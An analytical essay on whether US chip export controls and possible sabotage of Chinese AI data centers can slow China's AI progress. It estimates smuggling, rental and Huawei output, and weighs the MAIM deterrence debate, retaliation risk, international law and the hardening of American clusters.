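Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated chip smuggling in two ways. The first was to add up the cases that prosecutors and journalists had described, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases made up much of that total. Supermicro employees allegedly diverted about 80,000 chips, and Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported about 50,000 more than Nvidia could find in its data centers. Epoch AI discounted these figures because many of the allegations are unproven, then scaled them up to allow for undetected smuggling. The second way was to multiply the number of black-market dealers in China by how much each was likely to sell.

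Estimating from the export end gave a median of 530,000, estimating from the Chinese end gave a median of 700,000, and the combined estimate is 660,000. The agreement is encouraging, but the first figure depends heavily on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggling. Epoch AI based that guess partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may be a poor guide to how often server smuggling is detected.

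Trade statistics provide a separate check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. More recently, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips has reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, that is around a million H100s, which is higher than Epoch AI's median estimate. Nvidia has also stopped denying the problem. Jensen Huang said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion, but according to *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), he told the Senate on December 3, 2026, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it."

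Renting may be an even larger source. Subtracting legal and smuggled chips from ChinaTalk's total leaves roughly a million H100-equivalents abroad, or about a third of China's supply. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from different people. But it suggests that the November rule, if BIS enforces it, could matter as much as a successful crackdown on smuggling.

The rule seems to have had some effect already. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies have delayed or canceled since the rule came out. Data centers with large Chinese customers have until February 17, 2027, to get a license or cut those customers off, so the full effect won't be visible until next year.

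Stockpiles have mostly delayed the effect of the controls. Epoch AI cites estimates that Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China in 2024, when Huawei made about 200,000. The Nvidia chips were mainly models that the company had weakened to fit the rules. TechCentral reports that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent spent billions of dollars hoarding Nvidia chips. Huawei built a reserve of Korean memory, which Epoch AI expects to run out this year.

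A stockpile of chips also loses value quickly. McGuire writes that the compute used in a frontier training run has grown about 4.2-fold a year since 2018. At that rate, chips that could have trained a frontier model in 2024 would supply about 6 percent of the compute needed to train one in 2026.

### What Huawei can make

If Washington closed every other route, China would depend on its own AI chips, and Huawei makes most of the good ones. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. It expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips would provide less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's, and only 6 percent using the high estimate for Huawei and the low estimate for Nvidia.

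Epoch AI reached the figure by working out how much memory Huawei could get from each source. About half the chips use ordinary memory, which is slower but easier to make in China. Most of the rest depend on the old Korean stockpile or on smuggled memory. Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory is enough for only about 240,000 chips. So Huawei's output this year partly reflects past failures of the controls and would be hard to repeat. With only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's until 2028.

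Other estimates are lower. IFP (2026) calculated in March that the January rule might allow exports of up to a million chips, which would give China about four times the computing power it could manufacture this year. Since an H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, this puts Chinese production at around 250,000 H100-equivalents, less than a third of Epoch AI's figure for Huawei alone. A separate IFP comparison, cited by Hudson Institute, puts Huawei at 1 to 2 percent of American production, including the chips that Google and Amazon design for themselves. Epoch AI found that Broadcom, which helps make Google's chips, shipped the equivalent of two million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice what Epoch AI expects from Huawei in the whole year.

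The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong are a large amount of compute for Beijing to turn away. They equal about two thirds of Huawei's annual output by Epoch AI's estimate, and more than twice China's annual output by IFP's.

### From fewer chips to weaker models

The United States has at least seven times as much compute as China, yet its best models are only about half a year ahead. A simple calculation suggests that compute matters as much as Washington thinks, although critics of the controls see the short lead as a sign that it matters less.

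Egan (2025), in *Global Compute and National Security*, reports that better methods halve the compute needed for a given capability about every eight months, which is a 2.8-fold gain each year. Multiplied by McGuire's 4.2-fold growth in training compute, this means that the effective compute behind frontier models grows about 12-fold a year. If two countries know the same methods and one has R times as much compute, the other should trail by

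12 × log R ÷ log 12 months

| Compute advantage | Where the ratio comes from | Expected lag |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | Parrack's estimate for a leading American laboratory and a Chinese one | 6 months |
| 7 to 1 | Where AI compute has gone since 2022 | 9 months |
| 11 to 1 | The ratio Anthropic expects under tighter controls | 12 months |
| 25 to 1 | Nvidia's 2026 output against Huawei's | 16 months |
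| 100 to 1 | Nvidia's output against Huawei's, with only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory | 22 months |

The first row is the right one for comparing models, because no laboratory trains with a whole country's chips. Epoch AI notes that the top laboratories use only a minority of the world's AI compute. The six-month lag in that row also matches what testers observe. The inputs are rough, so the close match is partly luck, but a six-month gap in models is at least compatible with compute mattering a great deal.

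The table assumes that Chinese and American developers know the same methods. Chinese developers come close to matching American methods through their own research, distillation and leaks. If China's methods were three months behind, the expected lag in the first row would be nine months.

A chip shortage may limit how much a country can use its models before it limits how good they are. A company can train one good model by concentrating its chips, but it needs more chips for every customer it serves and every AI agent it runs for research. SemiAnalysis reported after the H20 reversal that DeepSeek still served most of its output from Western hardware, and that using Huawei's chips had delayed training of its next model. Comparing countries' best models therefore understates the controls' effect, and will understate it more as agents take over research.

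Chinese executives evidently feel the shortage. DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, has said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." Anthropic quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company as saying that access to restricted American chips would have a "huge, really huge" effect. These statements are more persuasive than official Chinese claims that the controls don't work, because a company gains little by telling investors and customers that it lacks chips.

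### What the controls have bought so far

Estimating how much time the controls have bought requires a guess at how many chips China would have had without them. According to McGuire, Nvidia earned 20 to 25 percent of its revenue in China before the controls. If Chinese buyers had kept that share of AI compute while the United States took about two thirds, the American advantage would be around three to one. It is now between seven and nine to one, so the controls may have multiplied it by two or three. Under the formula, that amounts to a delay of about four or five months if laboratories' shares of compute changed in proportion.

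That estimate could be too high. American cloud companies spend about seven times as much on AI data centers as Chinese ones do. McGuire attributes this gap mainly to the controls, but some of it would exist anyway because American companies have more money. Chinese researchers may also have found efficient methods sooner because chips were scarce. The estimate could also be too low, because the formula leaves out the experiments that Chinese laboratories never had the chips to run.

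By a rough estimate using the same method and ChinaTalk's total, Chinese developers would be about two months further behind if they had never been able to rent chips abroad, and a little over one month further behind if nobody had smuggled any. Without either, they would be about four months further behind. Rental and smuggling may therefore have prevented nearly as much delay as the controls have so far achieved.

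The controls should have more effect from now on. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year. If Chinese laboratories could only double theirs each year, the 3.5-to-one ratio between leading laboratories would reach seven to one at the end of 2027 and 14 to one at the end of 2028. The expected Chinese lag would grow from six months to nine, then to about 13, the lower end of what Anthropic hopes for. Large sales of H200 chips to China would keep the gap from growing this much. McGuire calculated that selling three million of them in 2026 would have given China more compute than it could produce itself in any year before 2028 or 2029.

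### Whether the controls build up China's chip industry

In May 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a "failure" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). He said they had given Chinese chipmakers the spirit to compete, while government support had sped up their development. If Nvidia's lost sales strengthen Huawei, the United States might gain a few months now but face a supply chain it can't control in the 2030s.

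*Escape Velocity*, by the analyst firm Futurum, finds that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose nearly 14-fold, from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion at the end of 2025. Futurum expects China to catch up in advanced memory in 2028. Epoch AI thinks Nvidia's advantage in usable memory will shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028.

But Huawei's sales are a poor measure of what Chinese industry can make, because many of the chips contained silicon from TSMC and memory from South Korea. Huawei's newest chip does about half as many calculations per second as the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. Even as memory becomes easier to get, SMIC's old tools will hold Huawei back, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030. McGuire calculates that even if Huawei increased its production a hundredfold by 2027, it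 would still make less than half as much compute as Nvidia.

Huawei also has more customers than it can supply, contrary to the objection's premise, so losing some of them to Nvidia would do little to slow it. Selling China finished chips would not weaken the controls on tools and memory, which are what limit Huawei, but it would immediately give Chinese laboratories more compute. Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang*, adds that as long as Nvidia can sell every chip it makes, each one sold to China is one fewer for an American buyer.

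Beijing's behavior since 2025 also weakens the case for selling chips to China. McGuire thought China was refusing the H20 to get something better. Washington then offered the H200, and Beijing left hundreds of thousands of them in Hong Kong. The Chinese government really does seem to want its companies to buy Chinese chips, and it can insist on this whatever Washington lets Nvidia sell. Controls may have strengthened that preference, but lifting them has not reversed it.

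The objection is stronger over a longer period. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits in its AI chips from 2030, which could partly make up for SMIC's old tools, and China may have better tools of its own some time after that. Egan also worries that American allies who resent the controls will look for suppliers elsewhere. These risks are reasonable to accept if you expect AI to transform the balance of power by 2030, but much more worrying if you expect it to take until 2045.

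### How to tell whether the controls are working

The lag between the two countries' best models is the obvious measure, but it must be adjusted for the speed of progress. If research speeds up in both countries, the American lead in capability could grow even if the lag holds steady at six months in 2028. If progress continues at its recent rate and the lag is still only six months at the end of 2028, despite a 14-to-one compute advantage between laboratories, that would be strong evidence that compute gains less time than the formula suggests.

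Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as China makes in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. If Huawei exceeded that share, or if a Chinese developer trained a near-frontier model entirely on Chinese-made chips, it would mean that Chinese chipmaking had advanced much faster than expected and that the controls on chipmaking tools and memory had failed.

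Prices on the Chinese black market may be the earliest sign of whether chip controls are working. Smuggled servers have sold for up to twice the manufacturer's price, which means buyers were short of chips and smuggling was costly. If the November rule works, the premium should rise in 2027, as companies that used to rent chips abroad look for them in China. If it falls while the rules stay the same, smugglers have probably found an easier route or Huawei's chips have become good enough to replace Nvidia's.

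## What sabotage would gain and what it would provoke

Even if Washington enforces its chip controls well, they probably won't add many more months to China's lag until 2028. But sabotage could slow a Chinese project within days. Nobody has publicly documented a state attack on a rival's frontier AI project, so the evidence has to come from attacks on nuclear programs and commercial data centers. Estimates of how long attacks delayed Iran's nuclear program range from almost no time to two years, and an AI project would probably recover faster.

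### Stuxnet

Stuxnet damaged uranium centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant in 2009 and 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated that it might have destroyed about 1,000 of the roughly 9,000 machines there. In *Confront and Conceal* (2012), the journalist David Sanger reported that Obama administration officials thought the operation had delayed Iran by 18 months to two years. They were judging their own government's work, so their estimate may be too high.

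In *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* (2013), Ivanka Barzashka found from international inspectors' records that Iran's enrichment capacity grew during the period of the Stuxnet attacks. She concluded that Stuxnet was not very effective and may have helped Iran by exposing weaknesses its engineers could then fix. The dispute over Stuxnet's effect is hard to settle because a program can grow during an attack but more slowly than it would have without one.

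Iran built up its own hacking forces afterwards. In 2012 attackers wiped about 30,000 computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, and others repeatedly knocked American banks' websites offline. American officials blamed Iran for both. A 2013 National Security Agency document, later published by The Intercept, described the bank attacks as retaliation for Western operations against Iran's nuclear sector. Iran is only known to have responded with cyberattacks, which supports Stokes's view that cyberattacks might not provoke large-scale retaliation. But Iran was much weaker than its attackers, so its response may be a poor guide to that of China, which is not much weaker than the United States.

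### Osirak

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad, before it began operating. Israel believed Iraq meant to use it to make plutonium for bombs. Iraq never replaced the reactor and never built a bomb, so people often cite the raid as proof that preventive strikes work.

Using newly available Iraqi sources, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer found in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid prompted Saddam Hussein to start a dedicated nuclear weapons program. Before the raid, Iraq had been drifting toward the ability to build a weapon but had no such program. The new program was secret and had to take a slower, more difficult technical route. Despite gross inefficiency, it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon a decade later. The 1991 Gulf War and the inspections that followed ended it.

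*Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb* (2011), by Hal Brands and David Palkki, uses captured Iraqi records to show that Saddam already hoped before the raid that a bomb would let Iraq fight a conventional war against Israel, so he might have ordered a weapons program even without the raid. Even so, Israel had destroyed a reactor that inspectors could visit, and within a few years it faced a program that those inspectors didn't know about.

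### The June 2025 strikes on Iran

Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in June 2025. President Trump said the strikes had "obliterated" them. The Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency estimated in a leaked early assessment that the strikes had set Iran's nuclear program back a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman said in July that the delay was one to two years. Rafael Grossi, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

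Part of the disagreement concerned material that the bombs may have missed. The agency estimated that Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for perhaps ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. Iran suspended cooperation with the agency after the attack, and inspectors could not confirm where the uranium was, so the attackers knew less about that part of the program than they had before.

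In September 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Adam Khoja of the Center for AI Safety published *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a defense of MAIM that compares it to the American effort to preempt Iran's nuclear program. Five months later, the United States and Israel were at war with Iran again. The comparison now looks like a warning that one round of sabotage can lead to another, and then to a much larger conflict.

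### Iran's attacks on Amazon's data centers

Iran retaliated in part by striking data centers run by Amazon, the largest cloud computing company. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported on March 3 that drones had directly hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates, and that a strike near a third site, in Bahrain, had damaged infrastructure there. Haranas's *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (2026) reported that the attacks damaged buildings and cut off power, and that the water used to fight the fires caused more damage.

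Amazon divides each region into separate zones that can back one another up. This works well against a fire or a power failure, which usually affects only one zone. But the drones disabled two of the three Emirati zones at once, which standard recovery plans did not allow for (TeleGeography, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*). Banking and payments were among the services that failed (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026).

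Many customers recovered long before the buildings did. The business news service EnterpriseAM reported that the ride-hailing company Careem, the delivery company Talabat and several others were running again while the app of ADCB, a large bank, was still down. Services were returning as they moved to Amazon sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM had moved its own website and restored the missing data from copies in its office.

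At the end of April, Amazon still expected repairs in the Emirates to take several months, and its status page listed 37 disrupted services there (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). Iran meanwhile kept attacking. It claimed in April to have destroyed the Bahrain site, and claimed so again in July, this time with cruise missiles. Amazon had not responded to the July claim when Euronews reported it (*Iran's IRGC claims attack on Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026).

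In mid-September Amazon told customers that it could not restore data held only in one of the Emirati zones or only in Bahrain. InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026) reports that the damage in Bahrain had spread across several zones and exceeded what Amazon's backup design could withstand. Amazon said it was replacing the equipment but gave no completion date. It also said that most customers had re-established their operations in other regions. The attacks had therefore closed some buildings for more than six months but disrupted most of the businesses using them for much less time.

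Iran's effect on the Gulf's AI plans is harder to judge. Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, argued in May that Iran had tried and failed to create hesitation about building in the Emirates. State-backed firms have kept working on a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, after adding protection for workers (The Washington Post, *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*). But OpenAI, which was expected to take a fifth of the campus, still had not signed a lease by September (Tom's Hardware, *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*). Iran's drones seem to have discouraged the prospective tenant more than the government that wanted the campus built.

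The Emirates are also considering underground data centers. Semafor's *Data centers are caught in the crossfire of the Iran war* cites a bunker builder who says building underground costs about twice as much as building above ground, or perhaps $200 million for a shelter the size of a Manhattan block. The chips in a large cluster cost far more than that. Cooling would be a harder problem than cost, and Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that developers could easily put frontier data centers underground.

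### What an attack on an AI project would leave intact

A developer whose data center burns down loses compute and any training done since it last saved a copy of the weights. It still has its backup copies, and its researchers still know how to train the next model. Bombing a centrifuge hall, by contrast, destroys machines that exist nowhere else.

Moving a training run is more difficult than moving a bank's app, because the run may need tens of thousands of chips that other people are already using. The delay therefore depends on how much compute survives. The formula for the effect of a chip shortage gives a rough answer. If effective compute at the frontier grows 12-fold a year, a country that loses a share f of its compute, and can't replace it, falls back by about

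12 × log(1 ÷ (1 − f)) ÷ log 12 months

| Share of compute lost | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| 25 percent | 1.4 months |
| 50 percent | 3.3 months |
| 67 percent | 5.3 months |
| 80 percent | 7.8 months |
| 92 percent | 12 months |

An attacker would have to destroy more than nine tenths of China's AI compute to gain a year. Roughly a third of the chips that Chinese companies use have been in data centers abroad, so destroying every AI chip in China would have gained only about five months. The November rule on remote access should reduce that share. But the 600,000 H200 chips in Hong Kong equal about a fifth of China's compute, and Beijing could approve their import the day after an attack.

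These figures are based on the assumption that the surviving companies would pool their chips, which would take time even if Beijing ordered it. An attack on one company could delay that company much longer. Chip controls would also prolong the damage by making replacements hard to buy. But the delay from a single attack can't last much longer than the repairs, and a covert operation that only spoiled a training run would leave the chips working.

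A short delay could still be valuable at the right moment. If AI had made a Chinese laboratory's research five times as fast, losing three months would deprive it of progress that once took 15 months. This is the best argument for keeping sabotage in reserve, but it also means the United States would be most tempted to act on a false alarm when the stakes were highest.

### Objections to MAIM

Under MAIM, the threat of sabotage is supposed to stop states from bidding for AI dominance at all, not merely delay them. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of IAPS argue that nuclear deterrence succeeds because a nuclear attack is unmistakable and retaliation is almost certain, and that neither condition holds for AI. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM relies on preemptive sabotage rather than retaliation, and that the risk of sabotage can deter a project's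 owner even if nobody would ever learn who did it. They want the arrangement to last only for some years, until states can replace it with one they can verify.

States would have to notice a dangerous project before they could sabotage it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) points out that intelligence agencies can count chips and data centers but may miss a better training method. Senior American officials said DeepSeek's R1 had surprised them in January 2025. A state could also spread false information to make its progress look slower than it was. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that frontier training needs enormous sites and that most laboratories are so poorly secured that a capable state can find out what they are doing.

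That reply is more convincing about American projects than Chinese ones. Delaney also expects China to be able to track technical work inside American laboratories, but Arnold thinks Chinese laboratories are much harder to infiltrate. If both are right, MAIM would restrain the United States more than China.

Even a well-informed government would have to decide how much progress is too much. AI improves in small steps, and Wildeford and Delaney ask at which step China is supposed to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest the point at which AI systems do all the research on their successors, which they call an intelligence recursion. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could be over in days or weeks, before anyone reacted. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it would take months or years.

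Hendrycks and Khoja also deny that deterrence needs a precise line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without specifying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the power grid. But automation is more gradual than a power cut. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on certain research tasks in seven months, and no particular rate clearly marks the start of a recursion. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that "AGI" would be too vague a trigger. This is a problem for Stokes, whose proposed planning for strikes depends on judging when China is about to reach AGI.

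A short delay might not deter anyone. Wildeford and Delaney note that a state can rebuild a data center or train somewhere else. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr add that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if a rival carries on. The rival has to spend money and effort on protection, and may choose less dangerous research methods to avoid an attack. If it ignores every warning, other states learn how determined it is. Their reply is reasonable, but it presents MAIM as a way to slow a race and leaves open whether MAIM can prevent one.

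A state could also attack because of a false alarm. Suppose an intelligence service recognizes 90 percent of genuine bids for superintelligence and wrongly raises the alarm over 5 percent of ordinary projects. If 20 projects in 1,000 are genuine, it will raise 18 correct alarms and 49 false ones, so nearly three out of four will be false. These numbers are invented, but any search for something rare has this problem. Arnold describes how fear could make matters worse, since each side expects to be attacked if it seems close to success and so has a reason to attack first.

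Hendrycks and Khoja say critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. They argue that frightened governments would consider sabotage with or without a doctrine, and that MAIM at least encourages them to discuss their limits and start with mild measures. They have a point, but a doctrine also leads agencies to prepare attacks in advance, and a government with an attack ready can act on a false alarm before anyone has checked it.

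The last objection is that rivals would not believe the threat. Training a model is normal business today, so a leader might assume that a rival threatening to bomb a data center over it was bluffing. Wildeford and Delaney also point to the 2018 American nuclear posture review, which suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might rather risk American domination than nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change as governments come to understand superintelligence, just as they changed toward nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

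Attitudes may well change, but the power grid example offered in support of MAIM weakens the case for it. If a vague threat of nuclear retaliation protects American power stations, it probably also protects American data centers, which MAIM requires China to be willing to attack. China's threat of sabotage would be most credible if it involved only covert operations, but those would also cause the shortest delays.

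### How China might respond

American officials have considered attacking a Chinese technology program before. In 1963 and 1964 the Kennedy and Johnson administrations studied ways to stop China from building an atomic bomb, including air strikes and covert sabotage. Johnson's advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson describe the episode in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000). China could not have struck the American mainland then, but it now has several hundred nuclear warheads and missiles that can reach American cities.

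William Hartung called the idea of striking Chinese data centers reckless and warned that it could start a shooting war between two nuclear powers. China would have many ways to retaliate without nuclear weapons. American agencies reported in 2024 that Chinese hackers had gained access to the computers of energy, water and transport systems so that they could disrupt those systems in a conflict. China could attack American data centers, whose physical protection is often weak. It could also blockade Taiwan or damage the island's chip factories, and the United States would then lose much of the advantage it had attacked China to preserve.

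Iran's behavior suggests that retaliation may not match the original attack, since it has struck or threatened data centers in disputes that began over other things. According to China Daily's *Iran says it hit Amazon's cloud computing center in Bahrain* (2026), Iran called its April strike on the Bahrain site a response to assassinations. It described the July strike as retaliation for American bombing of an unfinished nuclear plant (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*). In April it had also threatened the new AI campus in Abu Dhabi if Trump bombed Iranian power and desalination plants, as he had threatened to do (The Next Web, 2026). An American president who ordered a limited attack on a Chinese data center could not count on China to choose an equally limited target.

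Chinese commentators reacted angrily to Stokes's report. The news site Guancha, in *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), quoted Hartung's criticism and objected that a hypothetical technology was becoming an excuse to attack civilian infrastructure. It acknowledged that a think tank's report is not government policy, but said openly discussing such strikes poisons the atmosphere. 看看新闻's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), which featured a researcher from a Shanghai AI institute, attributed the proposal to American anxiety. These media reactions are little evidence of what Chinese generals would do.

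The Chinese response most harmful to American interests might be a secret, state-run program aimed at superintelligence. China's published AI plans concentrate on spreading the technology through the economy, but an attack could change its leaders' priorities, much as the Osirak raid seems to have pushed Saddam Hussein toward a bomb. Chinese developers would probably also stop publishing their best model weights, and outsiders would lose their main evidence of China's progress.

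### What international law allows

China can veto any Security Council resolution, so the United States could not get the council's approval to attack Chinese data centers and would have to claim self-defense. Many lawyers accept self-defense against an attack that has not begun, but only if it is imminent. The classic test comes from Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, who wrote after an 1837 British raid on an American ship, the *Caroline*, that the need must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". A government's training run is very unlikely to meet that test if it is still a few months from finishing and the government has threatened nobody. Israel claimed self-defense when it bombed Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor in 1981, and the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid, with the United States voting in favor.

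Hendrycks and Khoja, by contrast, argue that seeking total dominance through superintelligence could count as an act of war, which would make sabotage a proportionate form of self-defense. If governments accepted this argument, China could be the first to use it. American companies are ahead and say publicly that they are building automated researchers, so Chinese officials could make the case with better evidence than American officials could.

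The *Tallinn Manual* (2013), an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, concluded that Stuxnet was a use of force because it physically damaged equipment. It reported disagreement among its experts about whether Stuxnet was serious enough to be an armed attack, which would have given Iran a right to self-defense. An operation that ruined a training run without damaging any equipment would be even harder to classify. Many governments would consider it a violation of sovereignty, but Britain has said that international law contains no separate rule against violating sovereignty in cyberspace.

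Washington might instead call the operation a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act that a state may take to make another state stop breaking international law. It would have to be proportionate and stop short of force. The United States could cite Chinese theft of AI secrets as the original offense, but that argument would be weak because international law doesn't clearly forbid espionage.

If the two countries were already at war, either could lawfully attack a civilian data center only if it contributed effectively to military action and destroying it offered a definite military advantage. Iran said it had struck Amazon because the company supported the American military. The United States could make a similar claim about a Chinese cluster that trains models for the armed forces, though the same chips might later serve hospitals. An attacker must also weigh the expected harm to civilians,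 which is hard to predict because neither the attacker nor the customers may know which services depend on a given building.

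## Which should come first

The main argument for hardening American clusters first is that the United States would have to expect retaliation if it sabotaged a Chinese AI project, and its clusters are easy targets. Harris and Harris collected estimates that a $20,000 attack could close one for months. The argument against delaying sabotage until the clusters are hardened is that the strongest protection takes years to build, and China might be close to superintelligence before it is finished.

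### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose American sabotage delays Chinese developers by six months. Chinese retaliation would set the United States back nine months if its clusters are easy to damage, and two months if it has hardened them. The expected gain to the American lead is six months minus the chance of retaliation multiplied by the loss.

| Chance that China retaliates | Net gain with soft clusters | Net gain with hardened clusters |
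|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 months | 6 months |
| 25 percent | 3.75 months | 5.5 months |
| 50 percent | 1.5 months | 5 months |
| Two thirds | 0 | 4.7 months |
| 100 percent | −3 months | 4 months |

If there is a 50 percent chance that China retaliates, sabotage gains the United States 1.5 months when its own clusters are soft and five months when they are hardened. With soft clusters, the gain disappears once the chance of retaliation exceeds two thirds, but with hardened clusters the United States comes out ahead even if China is certain to retaliate.

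A single attack would probably cause a delay of less than six months, since a six-month delay would require destroying about 70 percent of China's compute. But the two-thirds threshold depends only on the ratio of the two delays, six months to nine, so it would be the same if both were a third as long.

The chance of retaliation is much harder to estimate. China might never trace covert sabotage, or might mistake it for an accident. But *Refining MAIM* (2025), a critique of mutual sabotage from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports that players representing the two countries in tabletop exercises commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and that both sides then carried on more slowly. A few games are weak evidence, but they suggest that Washington should plan for several rounds in which China nearly always retaliates. In the example, the United States would lose three months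 of its lead in each round if its clusters were poorly secured.

Harris and Harris would object that China may attack whatever Washington does, because an American project close to superintelligence is enough to provoke it. If so, the example wrongly counts attacks that would have happened anyway as results of sabotage. Suppose China has a 40 percent chance of attacking in any case, and American sabotage raises it to 50 percent. The sabotage is then responsible for only a tenth of the nine-month loss, and the net gain from sabotage with soft clusters rises to 5.1 months.

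This is a good answer to people who oppose sabotage for fear of retaliation, but it also strengthens the case for hardening. Hardening saves seven months if China attacks for any reason, so at a 50 percent chance of attack it saves three and a half months on average. It could also protect against other attackers. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* warns that data centers may increasingly attract adversaries who want to harm their rivals, and Iran has already struck Amazon data centers.

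### How waiting, leaks and war change the answer

Suppose that hardening takes two years and the government sabotages nothing until it is done. If there is a 50 percent chance that the decisive moment comes before then, waiting gains an average of 2.5 months, half of the five it would gain if the clusters were hardened in time. That is still more than the 1.5 months gained by attacking now. Waiting is worse only if that chance is above 70 percent.

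The government could instead start hardening its clusters immediately, keep sabotage in reserve, and attack while the clusters were still soft only if a crisis came early. With the same 50 percent chance of an early crisis, this would gain 3.25 months on average, more than either attacking now or waiting regardless of events.

But China can also harden its clusters during those two years. If that cut the delay from later American sabotage to two months, attacking from hardened clusters would gain only one month, less than attacking now. Waiting is better only if later sabotage would still cause a delay of more than two and a half months. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) gives another reason to expect sabotage to become less effective. As methods, chips and distributed training improve, developers will eventually be able to go beyond today's frontier without big data centers, so a government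 that waited too long might find few large targets left.

Model theft reduces the value of sabotage. Suppose Chinese spies have a 30 percent chance of stealing the best American model during the six-month delay, and that a theft would cancel the delay. The expected delay then falls to 4.2 months. Retaliation against poorly secured clusters would set the United States back 4.5 months on average, so sabotage would leave it slightly worse off. Sabotage might also make theft more likely, because a laboratory that has just lost a training run has a stronger motive to steal a model.

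The risk of a wider war can outweigh the gains from sabotage. If a war would set American AI back by five years, a 2.5 percent chance of starting one would cancel the gain from sabotage when clusters are soft, and a chance of slightly more than 8 percent would cancel it when they are hardened. This calculation counts only lost time, and a war could also kill millions of people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war. *Against racing to AGI* points out that a state that fired missiles at a data center to uphold deterrence would risk nuclear escalation. Hardening clusters would do little to reduce either danger. An official who thinks sabotage has a one in ten chance of leading to war should oppose it however well defended the clusters are.

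The example also assumes that China would retaliate against the clusters. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes a wargame in which a simulated Chinese attacker tried to delay American military transport. When the American team protected the main transport hubs but left important commercial services exposed, the attacker adapted. It aimed more to buy time than to do permanent damage. China could likewise respond to hardened clusters by attacking the power grid or Taiwan's chip factories, so the two-month loss in the example may be too low. Such attacks would also shift some of the harm from AI companies to the public.

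### The argument against waiting

Harris and Harris, who want offensive operations from the start, concede that acting is a big risk but think "waiting is an even bigger risk". One of their reasons is that, according to all the operators they interviewed, nobody knows whether a capability works until someone has used it against a real adversary. An untested cyberweapon might fail when the United States needs it.

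The operators are probably right about that, but each attack that China notices helps its engineers find weaknesses to repair, as Barzashka argued Stuxnet did for Iran. It also gives China a reason to retaliate while American clusters are still poorly defended. Through practice, the United States would learn something about its weapons but lose some of the surprise that makes them useful.

The case for early offense also depends on offense being ready before defense. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, warns that governments are slow and may not develop methods of sabotage in time. It also lists as an open question whether anyone could keep sabotaging a rival, and notes that past sabotage has typically happened in wartime, so leaders may be reluctant to order it in peacetime.

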